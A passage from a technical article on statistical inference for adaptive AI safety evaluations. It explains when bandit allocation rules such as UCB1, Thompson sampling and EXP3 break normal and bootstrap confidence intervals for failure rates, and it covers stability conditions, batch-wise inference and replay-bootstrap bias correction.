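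Khamaru and colleagues illustrate the failure by simulating 5,000 experiments of 1,000 queries each, using epsilon-greedy allocation with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and two arms of equal mean. The distribution of an arm's share of the queries had two separate peaks, one for experiments where that arm took the lead and one for experiments where the other did. The standardized error of the arm's average was far from normal.

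A bootstrap with fixed features uses the same $S_T$ in every resample, so it can't reproduce this variation. The wild version does handle unequal noise. Its covariance matrix is

$$S_T^{-1}\left(\sum_t \hat\varepsilon_t^{\,2}\,x_tx_t^\top\right)S_T^{-1},$$

where $\hat\varepsilon_t$ is the residual of query $t$. The textbook formula $\hat\sigma^2S_T^{-1}$ has a single noise variance for all queries, which is the pooling mistake again. Applied to the two categories with 50 and 1,000 queries, it also gives 0.069 for the safer one. Stability alone therefore doesn't make the textbook interval right for pass-or-fail data.

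### When the regression has the wrong shape

The regression also has to describe the failure rates correctly. Suppose an AI system fails on 2% of short prompts, 20% of medium prompts and 12% of long prompts, and the evaluator wants to estimate the unweighted average of these rates, 11.3%. The evaluator codes length as −1, 0 and 1, fits a straight line and averages its predictions over the three lengths. The table shows the resulting estimates with unlimited data under three allocations.

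| Share of queries (short, medium, long) | Estimated average |
|---|---|
| One third each | 11.3% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 17.4% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 9.9% |

Equal allocation happens to give the right average even though the line is wrong. A rule that concentrates on the length with the most early failures could produce either of the other splits. More queries in the same split would only narrow the interval around 17.4% or 9.9%. Keeping the features fixed or resampling whole records would not reveal the error, because both keep roughly the same mix of lengths.

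Freedman showed that, for independent records, the pairs bootstrap works even if the true relationship isn't a straight line. It then targets the line that best fits the population that produced the records. This result doesn't carry over to adaptive allocation, where the mix of prompts depends on the results, so there is no fixed population for the line to fit. Estimating a separate rate for each length avoids the problem here. With many features, the evaluator could set aside some queries for randomly chosen prompts to check the fitted shape.

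A logistic regression keeps predicted failure rates between 0 and 1, but it doesn't remove the effect of adaptive allocation. Zhang and colleagues show that the conditional variance of the terms used in such estimates depends on the changing selection probabilities. They correct for this by reweighting the data by those probabilities, which an evaluator can do only if the system recorded them.

### The cost of intervals that work for any rule

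Some intervals remain valid without stability. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity*, compare the normal interval for a combination $a^\top\beta$ of the coefficients with a widely used general-purpose interval. The latter centers on a slightly shrunken version of $\hat\beta$ and replaces the multiplier 1.96 with

$$R_T = \sqrt{d\log\!\left(\frac{TL}{\lambda}\right)+\log\frac1\alpha}+\sqrt\lambda\,S.$$

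Here $L$ and $S$ bound the sizes of the feature and coefficient vectors, $\lambda$ controls the shrinkage, and $1-\alpha$ is the coverage. The formula assumes noise with a scale of 1. With five features, 10,000 queries, 95% coverage and $L$, $S$ and $\lambda$ all equal to 1, the multiplier is about 8.0. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the interval is about four times as wide as the normal one. The ratio of the widths grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d\log T}$, which Praharaj and Khamaru call the "price of adaptivity".

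A better estimator can't always avoid this extra width. Khamaru and colleagues prove that, with two or more features and a large enough budget, there is a selection rule and a combination of coefficients for which every estimator's worst-case squared error, relative to the usual variance, is at least of order $d\log T$. For kernel regression, which fits a smooth curve instead of a straight line, *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (2026) gives an example in which a valid interval's width must grow with the square root of the information gain, a measure of how much the queries can reveal about the curve. These results are worst cases. Under a stable rule, the normal interval is valid in large samples without the extra width, provided that it uses the right noise variance.

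Khamaru and colleagues also offer a compromise, online debiasing, which adds a weighted sum of the residuals to $\hat\beta$, with each weight fixed before its outcome arrives. The corrected estimate is approximately normal under weaker conditions than stability, but the theorem assumes a constant noise variance, so pass-or-fail data would need a further adjustment. The interval for an average over categories is also wider, because $S_T$ remains random and may depend on the estimate. For two categories with 90 and 10 queries, the interval for the average is at least 34% wider than the usual one by their formula.

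### What autoregressions show

Economists have long dealt with regressors that depend on past outcomes. In a first-order autoregression,

$$y_t = \alpha y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,$$

each outcome becomes the regressor for the next one (here $\alpha$ is the coefficient to estimate). This is the best-studied parallel to adaptive testing. If $\alpha$ is between −1 and 1, the series is stationary. It keeps returning toward its mean, and the average of $y_{t-1}^2$ settles at a fixed value, so the stability condition holds.

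Gonçalves and Kilian (2004), in *Bootstrapping autoregressions with conditional heteroskedasticity of unknown form*, proved that three bootstraps work for stationary series even if the variance of the errors depends on the past. The fixed-design wild bootstrap keeps the observed $y_{t-1}$ as regressors. The recursive wild bootstrap generates a new series in which each artificial outcome feeds into the next, and its proof needs somewhat stronger assumptions. The pairs bootstrap redraws $(y_t, y_{t-1})$ together. A bootstrap can therefore ignore the feedback from outcomes to regressors and still be valid.

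Resampling residuals as if they were iid fails in the same setting, even when the bootstrap rebuilds the series recursively. The table shows the coverage of nominal 90% intervals in simulations by Gonçalves and Kilian, with 10,000 series per setting. In the rows with changing variance, a large error makes the next error more variable.

| Coefficient and errors | Length | Recursive, iid residuals | Recursive wild | Fixed-design wild | Pairs |
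|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$, changing variance | 50 | 77.5% | 88.9% | 87.9% | 89.5% |
| $\alpha=0$, changing variance | 400 | 68.5% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 89.9% |
| $\alpha=0.9$, iid errors | 50 | 83.9% | 83.2% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| $\alpha=0.9$, iid errors | 400 | 90.0% | 89.7% | 88.3% | 88.6% |

More data make the iid version worse in the first setting, because it converges to the wrong variance. Prášková (2002), in *Bootstrap in nonstationary autoregression*, likewise found that the classical residual bootstrap fails when the errors have unequal variances, and that a wild bootstrap can fix this. The last two rows show that when the series depends strongly on its past, the fixed-design and pairs versions, which ignore feedback, have lower coverage in short samples than the recursive ones. The difference nearly disappears by 400 observations.

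At $\alpha=1$, known as a unit root, the series is a random walk. It no longer returns to a mean, and the sum of $y_{t-1}^2$ stays random however long the series gets, even after rescaling. Stability fails, much as it does when two arms tie. *Bootstrapping Nonstationary Autoregressive Processes with Predictive Regression Models* (2023) gives the limit of the standardized error as

$$\frac{\tfrac12\left[W(1)^2-1\right]}{\sqrt{\int_0^1W(t)^2\,dt}},$$

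where $W$ is a Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. The numerator is negative whenever $W(1)$ lies between −1 and 1, which happens 68% of the time, so the estimate is usually too low.

*Bootstrapping Unstable First-Order Autoregressive Processes* (1991) proved that the standard bootstrap is invalid at a unit root, even with normal errors, because the bootstrap distribution has a random limit. *The Grid Bootstrap and the Autoregressive Model* (Hansen, 1999) measured how often nominal 90% intervals miss the true coefficient in a regression that also fits a time trend. At a unit root with 240 observations, the normal interval missed 77% of the time, and a studentized bootstrap that rebuilt the series from the estimated coefficient missed 33% of the time. Nearly all of that bootstrap's misses were on one side, and it did no better with 240 observations than with 60.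 A studentized bootstrap with fixed regressors would approach the normal interval in large samples, so it should miss about as often.

Rebuilding the series doesn't solve the problem, because the series' behavior near a unit root depends on $n(\alpha-1)$, where $n$ is its length, and the estimate of $\alpha$ is never precise enough to determine this quantity. An evaluator has the same difficulty when two failure rates are nearly equal, because the behavior of the allocation rule depends on the gap between them, measured in standard errors.

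The bootstrap can still work outside the stationary case. *Bootstrapping Explosive Autoregressive Processes* (Basawa, Mallik and colleagues, 1989) proved that it works for series that grow explosively, even though the limiting distributions aren't normal. A bootstrap that regenerates the data can therefore succeed where the normal approximation fails. Its validity also depends on what is being estimated. *Bootstrapping Autoregressive Processes with Possible Unit Roots* (Inoue and Kilian, 2002) found that the standard bootstrap remains valid in many applied cases with an exact unit root, including for the slopes of autoregressions with a steady drift.

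Hansen's fix simulates the series at each candidate value of $\alpha$ and keeps the values for which the observed statistic is not unusually large or small. When the series had a unit root, the resulting interval missed the true value about 5% of the time on each side, as intended. The method requires good estimates of everything else that affects the statistic's distribution, which is a problem when two arms are nearly tied. If we try every candidate rate for one arm, we still have to estimate the other arm's rate, and an error of one standard error in that estimate is enough to change how often the allocation rule picks each arm.

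## Allocation rules under which the intervals stay valid

Some rules produce predictable query counts even when failure rates tie, and for those rules the ordinary intervals work in large samples. The condition is stability, which the regression setting required in matrix form. For arms it is simpler. Each arm $a$ must have a non-random number $n_a$, growing without limit as the budget grows, such that its actual count $N_a$ satisfies

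$$\frac{N_a}{n_a} \to 1 \quad\text{in probability}.$$

The evaluator doesn't need to know $n_a$, which usually depends on the true failure rates. Because $n_a$ doesn't have to be a fixed share of the budget, a count that grows only with the logarithm of the budget can still be stable.

### Why settled counts restore the normal interval

Lai and Wei's 1982 theorem implies that under a stable rule each arm's standardized error tends to a standard normal. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, show why by splitting the error of an arm's average into two factors:

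$$\sqrt{N_a}\,(\hat p_a - p_a) = \sqrt{\frac{n_a}{N_a}}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_a}}\sum_{t:\,A_t=a}(Y_t-p_a).$$

Under stability, the first factor converges to 1. The second is a sum of martingale differences, meaning that each error has mean zero given the earlier results, even when allocation is adaptive. Their conditional variances add up to $p_a(1-p_a)N_a/n_a$, which converges to the constant $p_a(1-p_a)$ under stability, so the sum is approximately normal by a martingale central limit theorem. Under explore-then-commit with tied arms, an arm ends with either a quarter or three quarters of the queries, so no single $n_a$ satisfies the stability condition and the variance stays random.

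The errors of different arms are also independent in the limit, so the result applies to an unweighted average of category rates. Both bootstraps approach the normal interval in large samples, so stability makes them valid too, for both one-sided bounds and two-sided intervals. The exception is a residual bootstrap that pools noise across arms.

Praharaj and Khamaru call stability "essentially necessary" for normality. An unstable rule can still give correct two-sided coverage by coincidence. Explore-then-commit does so at a tie, but its one-sided bounds were wrong there.

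The table groups rules that direct more tests to arms with more observed failures by whether the number of tests per arm stabilizes. MOSS is an upper-confidence-bound rule with a smaller bonus for well-tested arms. EXP3 picks arms at random, with probabilities that depend exponentially on their past results.

| Rule | One arm has the highest failure rate | Several arms tie for the highest |
|---|---|---|
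| Explore-then-commit, half the budget on exploration | Counts settle | Counts stay random |
| UCB1 | Counts settle | Equal shares |
| MOSS and related rules | Open question | Counts stay random |
| Thompson sampling | Counts settle | Counts stay random |
| Thompson sampling with added optimism | Counts settle | Equal shares |
| EXP3 | No proof | Counts can stay random |
| Regularized EXP3 | Counts settle | Equal shares |

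### Upper-confidence-bound rules

In the standard rule, UCB1, the bonus is $f/\sqrt{N_a}$, with $f=\sqrt{2\ln T}$ for a budget of $T$ queries. Testing an arm shrinks its bonus, so the rule keeps the indices of all arms roughly equal. Wang and colleagues use this to predict the counts, replacing each average with the true rate and solving for the counts that make the indices equal. With failure rates of 20% and 10% and 10,000 queries, the riskier category gets about 9,120 and the safer one about 880. If the two rates are equal, each category gets 5,000.

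Noise in the averages moves the counts away from these values. For two categories that both fail 10% of the time, the same equations give each count a standard deviation of about 10%, or 500 queries, when the total is 10,000 queries. At a million queries the standard deviation is still 8%, because $f$ rises only from 4.3 to 5.3. UCB1 is stable, but its counts converge so slowly that no realistic budget brings them close to the limit. Wang and colleagues prove that the bias in the standardized error of tied arms shrinks at the same rate, $1/f$, though the resulting one-sided errors were small in the earlier pass-or-fail examples.

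Whether an upper-confidence-bound rule is stable depends on the size of its bonus. Praharaj and Khamaru report earlier proofs that the rule is stable if $f$ grows faster than $\sqrt{2\ln\ln T}$. This threshold is the number of standard errors by which an average strays from its true value at its worst moments over a long run. If $f$ stays constant, the noise never becomes small relative to the bonus, and the rule is unstable.

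MOSS has this problem late in the evaluation. Its bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{0,\;\ln(T/(K N_a))\}}{N_a}}$$

for $K$ arms. With two arms and 10,000 queries, the multiplier of $1/\sqrt{N_a}$ is about 2.0 for an arm with 100 queries, 0.8 for one with 2,500, and zero from 5,000 onward. UCB1 uses 4.3 throughout.

The proof of instability is by contradiction. If all arms have the same distribution, a stable rule must, by symmetry, split the queries equally, so suppose it has done so after a fraction $1/(2K)$ of the budget. There is then a fixed positive chance that one arm's index stays above a threshold for the rest of the evaluation while every other index lies below it. In that case, the leading arm gets all the remaining queries. With two arms, it ends with at least 75% of all queries, which contradicts the equal split that stability requires.

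Praharaj and Khamaru prove this for nine rules, including several that suit pass-or-fail data because they build the bonus from the binomial distribution. In their 5,000 simulations of each rule, with 10,000 queries and two identical arms, the normal intervals had coverage substantially below the stated level for every rule.

### Thompson sampling

Plain Thompson sampling is stable only when no arms tie for the highest failure rate. Han (2026) proves this in *Thompson sampling* for a version with normal distributions. An arm's query count settles if its failure rate is below the highest or it alone has the highest. When several arms tie for the highest, their shares of the queries converge to a random limit, and their standardized errors converge to a non-normal distribution. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) reports simulations of two arms with standard normal noise, in which the counts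 settled when the means differed by 1 but not when they were equal.

Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, explain the instability with two equal arms. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the arms' standardized errors after $t$ queries. The probability of testing arm 1 next is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{N_2}{t}}\,W_1-\sqrt{\frac{N_1}{t}}\,W_2\right).$$

More data make the averages more precise, but $W_1$ and $W_2$ don't shrink, because they are errors divided by their own standard errors. The errors that enter the confidence interval therefore keep affecting the allocation. For example, if both arms have had the same number of queries so far, a lead of one standard error gives arm 1 an 84% chance of the next query, whether the evaluator has made 100 queries or a million.

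Yan and Zhong study two changes to the rule. One multiplies the variance of its random draws by a factor that grows slowly with the budget, such as $(1+\ln\ln T)^2$. At 10,000 queries this factor is about 10.4, and with the same lead, arm 1 then has only a 62% chance of being chosen. The other keeps the variance unchanged and adds a bonus like UCB1's, with a slowly growing multiplier. With either change, arms that tie for the highest rate share the queries equally in the limit, every other arm's count also settles, and the ordinary interval is valid for each arm.

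They tested this with six arms whose means were 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, normal noise and 5,000 runs per setting. The 95% interval for the first arm had coverage clearly below 95% under plain Thompson sampling and close to 95% under both modified versions. Raising the factor above $(1+\ln\ln T)^2$ brought little further improvement. A one-sided test for a difference between two equal arms also rejected too often under the plain rule, but rejected about 5% of the time under the modified ones.

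An arm's query count can be settled and still be small. By Han's large-budget formula, an arm whose rate is $\Delta$ below the highest gets about $2\sigma^2\ln T/\Delta^2$ of the $T$ queries, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. For failure rates of 10% and 20% with $\sigma=0.3$, the safer category gets about 166 of 10,000 queries, or about 250 of a million. Its expected number of failures rises only from 17 to 25, so its interval keeps many of the small-sample problems even when the budget is a hundred times larger.

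Some intervals from plain Thompson sampling also remain valid when categories tie. Shen, Zenati and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments*, require the data to settle only in the direction that the target quantity depends on. Suppose two of three categories tie for the highest failure rate and the third is safer. The third gets so few queries that it contributes nearly all the variance of the unweighted average. Its query count settles, so by their condition the interval for the average is valid in the limit, even though the other two counts remain random. The condition doesn't guarantee a valid interval for the average of only the two tied categories.

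Shen and colleagues verify their condition for LinUCB, an upper-confidence-bound rule that scores prompts by regression on their features, provided the regression has the right form. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows that LinUCB may never converge if the form is wrong.

### Lowest regret and valid inference conflict

Bandit researchers judge allocation rules mainly by regret. When failures count as rewards, regret is how many fewer failures a rule is expected to find than if it spent every query on the arm that fails most often. For a fixed number of arms, the best possible worst-case regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$. MOSS achieves this rate, while the upper bound on UCB1's regret is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln T}$.

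Praharaj and Khamaru left open whether any optimistic rule could have both the best regret and stable counts. In *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) prove that no rule, optimistic or otherwise, can have both under a slightly stronger definition of stability. Intuitively, if two failure rates differ by a few multiples of $1/\sqrt T$, ignoring the difference adds regret of order $\sqrt T$, so a rule with the lowest regret must respond to differences of that size. Random errors in the averages are also that size, so they can't be distinguished from real differences.

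For a fixed number of arms, EXP3 has regret of order $\sqrt T$, so it can't be stable in this sense. Halder and colleagues modify it by penalizing very small selection probabilities and setting a minimum probability for every arm. When several arms tie, the original objective has infinitely many solutions, and the penalty leaves only one. They prove that the number of queries to each arm settles under the modified rule, but regret is larger by a power of $\ln T$. In 1,000 simulated evaluations of 100,000 pass-or-fail outcomes, with three arms whose success rates were 90%, 30% and 10%, coverage was close to the stated level for levels from 75% to 99%. When all three arms had a success rate of 70%, each got about a third of the queries.

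The theory is less informative for budgets that evaluators can afford. One setting the paper suggests is a minimum probability of $(\ln T)^2/\sqrt T$. For a million queries this is 19%, so with three arms more than half the budget is spread evenly. For 100,000 queries it is 42%, which is impossible with three arms because the minimums would add up to more than 100%. The paper also bounds the average relative error of the shares at every budget, but with the same setting and a million queries the bound is above 700%.

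For many evaluators the extra regret isn't a real loss, because the queries that bandit theory counts as wasted on rarely failing categories narrow the intervals for those categories, and usually for the unweighted average as well. At 10,000 queries, inflating the variance of Thompson sampling by $(1+\ln\ln T)^2$ gives the safer categories about eight times as many queries, according to the large-budget formulas. Those queries are a loss when the purpose is to find as many distinct failures as possible, but an evaluator who wants a bound on the failure rate would probably want many of them anyway.

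### Testing in batches

Evaluators often send many prompts in parallel and update the allocation only between batches. Zhang and colleagues study this case with a fixed number of batches that grow in size. If two arms have different rates and each arm keeps a fixed minimum selection probability, Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and upper-confidence-bound rules are all stable. If the rates are equal, none of these rules is stable, and the least-squares estimate of the difference is non-normal under all three. UCB1 therefore loses its stability guarantee for equal rates when the evaluator runs it in a few large batches, because it can no longer correct an early lead one query at a time.

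The size of the error can be worked out for two equal batches. Suppose two categories have the same failure rate, the first batch tests them equally, and Thompson sampling sets the probabilities for the second. If category 1 leads by $d$ standard errors after the first batch, it gets a share $\Phi(d)$ of the second. Let $x=\Phi(d)-\tfrac12$. Given $d$, the standardized error of the unweighted average over both batches is approximately normal with

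$$\text{mean } -\frac{x\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-x^2)}} \quad\text{and variance } 1-\frac{x^2}{2(1-x^2)}.$$

Since $x$ and $d$ have the same sign, the mean is never positive. Averaging numerically over $d$, we find that the 95% upper bound for the average is below the true value in 7.8% of evaluations, however large the batches. The two-sided interval for the difference between the categories excludes the true difference in 5.6% of evaluations.

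Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of error with more batches. They simulated 25 batches of Thompson sampling, with every selection probability kept between 5% and 95%. Intervals for the difference between arms had coverage below 95%, even when the true difference was not zero but was small compared with the noise. In a separate experiment with batches of 25 queries and 100,000 runs, the ordinary test for a difference rejected too often when the arms were equal.

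Their repair analyzes each batch separately. Once a batch begins, its selection probabilities no longer change, so the counts within it are predictable even if nobody could have predicted them at the start of the evaluation. Let $\hat\Delta_b$ be the difference between the two averages in batch $b$, and let $n_{b1}$ and $n_{b2}$ be the counts, with $n$ queries in each batch. For $B$ batches and noise level $\sigma$, the statistic

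$$\frac{1}{\sqrt B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sqrt{\frac{n_{b1}\,n_{b2}}{n}}\;\frac{\hat\Delta_b-\Delta}{\sigma}$$

tends to a standard normal whether or not the arms tie. The interval contains every $\Delta$ for which this value lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

Suppose one batch of 100 queries is split 50–50 and another batch of 100 is split 90–10. The square roots are 5 and 3, so the estimate gives the first batch a weight of 5/8 and has a standard error of $0.177\sigma$. Pooling both batches would give a standard error of $0.154\sigma$, so the valid interval is about 15% wider than the pooled one.

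Pass-or-fail outcomes have different variances in different arms, so the evaluator should divide each batch's error by a standard error that allows for unequal variances. The same argument then applies to the unweighted average of the two rates and its upper bound. This method needs enough failures from every arm in every batch, so it suits a few large batches better than many small ones. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, it also kept its error rate near 5% when both arms' means drifted together between batches, as might happen if a provider updates a model during testing.

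### Rules that follow estimated variance

All the rules so far concentrate on arms with high failure rates, so they give no clear allocation when arms tie. A rule that allocates by variance avoids this problem. Saha and colleagues prove that if the variances are known, their basic rule gives each arm a share of the budget proportional to its variance, to within one query, whatever the average scores are. Two arms with equal failure rates have equal variances, so each gets half.

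In practice the rule has to estimate the variances, but this makes the shares only slightly random. For two categories that each fail 10% of the time, with 10,000 queries in total, each share has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points around 50%, compared with about 5 points under UCB1. The ratio between these figures grows with the budget $T$, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ under this rule but only $1/\sqrt{\ln T}$ under UCB1. Ordinary intervals should therefore work well with a few well-tested categories. This conclusion follows from the general theorem on stability, since Saha and colleagues bound the estimation error and don't study confidence intervals.

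The argument fails if the rule stops testing an arm. An arm with no observed failures has an estimated variance of zero, and a rule that allocates by this estimate alone never tests it again. Suppose two categories both fail 10% of the time and each gets ten initial queries. In 45% of evaluations, exactly one of them shows no failures. The rule then gives the whole remaining budget to the other, as explore-then-commit would, and the evaluator reports a failure rate of zero for the category that showed none. Saha and colleagues avoid this by first testing every arm several times and then allocating by an upper confidence bound on each variance, which stays above zero.

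### Thousands of prompts with a few runs each

Stability describes what happens to each arm as its count grows. If the arms are 1,000 individual prompts with two to ten runs each, the counts never become large, so the theorem does not apply to them. In the earlier example of two runs plus extra runs after a disagreement, a true rate of 10% was estimated as 4.2%.

More runs help less than one might expect. Suppose each prompt's number of runs ends up proportional to its estimated variance. If a prompt's measured rate is too high by a small amount $\delta$, its estimated variance rises by $(1-2p)\delta$, and its number of runs rises by the fraction $(1-2p)\delta/[p(1-p)]$. Putting this into the covariance formula for the bias gives about

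$$-\frac{1-2p}{n}$$

for a prompt with about $n$ runs. For two categories with 5,000 queries each and a failure rate of 10%, the bias is below 0.02 percentage points, while the standard error of each rate is 0.42 points.

Averaging over 1,000 prompts shrinks the standard error but not the bias, because the biases all have the same sign. With 1,000 runs per prompt, a million in total, the bias at a failure rate of 10% is −0.08 percentage points and the standard error is 0.03, so a typical 95% interval lies entirely below the true rate. For the bias to be small compared with the standard error at this failure rate, the number of runs per prompt must be well above seven times the number of prompts, and hardly any evaluation has close to that many.

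One solution is to have the allocation rule choose among a few categories, then draw a prompt at random, with replacement, from the chosen category. Each query then fails with probability equal to the category's average failure rate, so the evaluation has a few arms with many queries each, and the results on stable rules apply.

Another valid rule is to decide on repeated runs before seeing any results, as Cheng and colleagues did. They prove that their fixed design achieves the best possible rate, as the numbers of tasks and repeats grow, for the average width of an interval that is valid for every bank, in the worst case among banks where all the planned runs of each task agree. Using earlier outcomes to choose later runs can't improve on that rate, though the width could still differ by a constant factor. Adaptive repeats may still do better on banks where results vary from run to run.

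### Checks before the evaluation

An evaluator can test an allocation rule on simulated outcomes before querying the model. The simulation should use the real allocation code, the planned budget and batch size, and plausible failure rates, including rates that are exactly tied and rates that differ by about half, one and two standard errors. It should record how often the one-sided upper bound falls below the true rate, because two-sided coverage can hide this error. With 5,000 simulated evaluations, an estimated error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 5% from 8%.

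The spread of the counts shows whether allocation is causing the problem. Yan and Zhong divide a tied arm's count by its equal share and compute the variance of this ratio over repeated simulations. For two tied arms, the variance is 0.25 at every budget under explore-then-commit with half the budget used for exploration, 0.083 in the two-batch example of Thompson sampling, and about 0.01 at 10,000 queries under UCB1 with failure rates of 10%. Repeating the simulation with a much larger budget shows whether the variance falls, but under UCB1 it falls so slowly that the error rate of the bound is more useful.

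A minimum share for every arm limits the damage from an unlucky start but doesn't stabilize an unstable rule. If both categories in the two-batch example are guaranteed a quarter of the second batch, the upper bound for the average still fails in 6.5% of evaluations, down from 7.8%. The minimum is more useful for ensuring that each category has enough data. The evaluator needs 1,000 queries to expect ten failures from a category that fails 1% of the time, regardless of the other results. If the evaluator schedules these queries in advance and analyzes them separately, they also support an exact binomial bound for each category under any allocation rule.

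## Rerunning the allocation rule inside the bootstrap

A replay bootstrap simulates the whole evaluation, including the allocation rule, so the number of tests each arm receives depends on the simulated outcomes. Simulating those outcomes requires a failure rate for each arm, and the evaluator has only estimates of those rates.

### One replay, step by step

The evaluation ended with 18 failures in 90 role-play queries and 1 failure in 10 translated queries, so the estimated average of the two failure rates is 15%.

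1. Compute each category's observed failure rate, here 20% and 10%.
2. Start the allocation rule with an empty history. Whenever it picks a category, draw a 1 with probability equal to that category's observed rate and a 0 otherwise, and feed the outcome back to the rule.
3. Stop after the same budget of 100 queries and compute the estimate as before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.

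In one replay, role-play might have one failure in its first ten queries and translation might have two. The rule then assigns the next 80 queries to translation, which might produce seven more failures. Both measured failure rates are 10% (1/10 for role-play and 9/90 for translation), so this replay's estimate is 10%. Translation gets 90 queries in 27% of replays.

The observed rates in this example happen to equal the true ones, so the replays have exactly the same distribution as real evaluations. Their estimates average 12.8%, a bias of −2.2 percentage points, which the pairs bootstrap estimated as zero.

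The choice of interval matters more here than under a fixed plan. The 5% and 95% points of the replayed estimates are about 5% and 21%. The percentile upper bound is therefore 21%, while the basic upper bound is twice the original estimate minus the 5% point, or 30% − 5% = 25%. On average, the bias puts the original estimate below the truth and the replayed estimates below the original estimate. The percentile interval therefore counts the bias twice, whereas the basic interval shifts upward to offset it.

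### From clinical trials to language models

The method comes from clinical trials that assign more patients to the treatment that seems to be working. In *Bootstrap methods for adaptive designs*, Rosenberger and Hu (1999) simulated the assignment rule using the observed response rates, then ranked the simulated rates to get a percentile interval. Its coverage was close to nominal in most of their cases. Their simulation could also include patients who joined late or whose responses were delayed. An evaluator who sends prompts in parallel can simulate the delay between batches in the same way.

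*Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews the later simulation studies of such bootstraps for this kind of trial. In those studies, coverage was slightly too low for some response rates, but the intervals were often wider than necessary. The review also reports that bootstrap coverage can be substantially too low for trials that may stop early.

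Lane (2019), in *Conditional Information and Inference in Response-Adaptive Allocation Designs*, proposed keeping only the replays whose query counts match the real ones. These replays show only how the estimate varies among evaluations that ended with the same split. Unlike a residual bootstrap with fixed counts, this method accounts for the unusual outcomes that lead to that split. Lane also uses a conditional estimate, which is the set of rates for which the expected measured rates, given the observed counts, equal the rates actually measured. For the split of 90 and 10 above, it is about 19% for role-play and 15% for translation. The translation estimate is higher than the measured rate of 10% because a category that the rule dropped usually looks safer than it is.

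One rule Lane tested resembles a search for failures. An urn starts with one ball per arm, a ball is drawn to choose the arm for each trial, and every success adds another ball for that arm. The table shows coverage after 50 trials for intervals that should contain both arms' true rates 95% of the time.

| True success rates | Normal intervals | Replay | Replay with matching counts |
|---|---|---|---|
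| 10% and 10% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 30% and 30% | 91.2% | 92.6% | 95.2% |
| 50% and 50% | 91.2% | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| 70% and 70% | 91.2% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| 90% and 10% | 94.0% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

Replay usually improves on the normal interval, but neither version reaches 95% coverage everywhere. The high figures in the top row are misleading because Lane excluded experiments in which an arm had no successes or no failures. An arm with a true rate of 10% has no successes in 25 trials about 7% of the time, and replay then gives it an interval of zero width. Matching counts requires many replays because most simulated splits differ from the real one. Lane's proof of validity in large samples also assumes that each arm's share of the trials converges.

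*A new inferential approach for response-adaptive clinical trials* (Baldi Antognini, Novelli and Zagoraiou, 2022) combines the bootstrap with a variance-stabilizing transformation, which puts the estimated rates on a scale where their noise depends less on the true rates. For a failure rate $p$, the standard transformation is $\arcsin\sqrt{\hat p}$, whose variance after a fixed number $n$ of queries is about $1/(4n)$ whatever $p$ is. This reduces the error from simulating at a slightly wrong rate. The paper reports better results than with likelihood-based and randomization-based methods, whatever the allocation procedure.

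### Subtracting the simulated bias

Chen and colleagues used replay to correct the estimates of bandit rules. They simulate each arm's outcomes from a normal distribution with the observed mean and variance. If the simulated averages for an arm have mean $\bar p^*$, the simulated bias is $\bar p^* - \hat p$, and subtracting it gives the corrected estimate

$$2\hat p - \bar p^*.$$

In the two-category example, this correction raises the estimated average from 15% to 17.2%. The original estimate happened to be exactly right, so this makes it worse. The correction accounts for the average error over many evaluations, regardless of whether a particular estimate is too low.

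Chen and colleagues tested the correction on the pass-or-fail experiments described earlier, with 1,000 replays per correction. The table shows the remaining bias in percentage points, and the bias of the unweighted average before and after correction.

| Rule | 30% arm, corrected | 60% arm, corrected | Average, before | Average, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | −0.4 | −0.1 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
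| Upper confidence bound | +0.2 | 0.0 | −2.1 | +0.1 |
| Thompson sampling | +1.4 | +0.1 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +0.3 | −4.5 | −6.7 | −2.1 |

The correction reduced the bias of the average under every rule. Under Thompson sampling, it overcorrected the estimate for the 30% arm, leaving it too high by nearly half the size of the original bias. An overestimate does little harm to a safety claim. The remaining bias of −4.5 points under epsilon-greedy is more serious because it still makes that arm look safer than it is. With normally distributed outcomes, the correction also left about 40% of the bias for the worse arm under the upper-confidence-bound rule.

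Their theory covers only explore-then-commit with two arms. For normal outcomes, they prove that the logarithm of the simulated bias divided by the logarithm of the true bias tends to 1 as exploration gets longer. They caution that the biases themselves need not agree. The bias shrinks as exp(−gap²/2), where the gap between the arms is measured in standard errors. If the true gap is five and the estimated gap is four, the simulated bias is about 90 times too large. If the gaps are ten and nine, it is about 13,000 times too large, even though the two logarithms are closer in relative terms. These errors do no harm in practice, because both biases are tiny when the gap is that wide, but the theorem gives little information about the cases where a correction is needed.

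For explore-then-commit with half the budget spent on exploration, the true bias is largest at an exact tie, and any estimated gap makes the simulated bias smaller. Combining the bias formula with the large-sample distribution of the estimated gap shows that, at a tie, the simulated bias averages $\sqrt{0.6}$, or 77%, of the true bias. The correction therefore leaves almost a quarter of the bias on average, however large the budget.

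Simulating outcomes from a normal distribution also works poorly when failures are rare. Chen and colleagues prove that, when one arm's outcome is random and the other's is fixed, the simulated bias may shrink with longer exploration at a faster exponential rate than the true bias. Their limit on the ratio of the two rates depends on how heavy the tails of the outcome distribution are, and is about 2 for a failure rate of 10% and about 11 for a rate of 1%. An evaluator with pass-or-fail data can avoid this mismatch by drawing zeros and ones, as in the steps above.

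### Why replay fails at a tie

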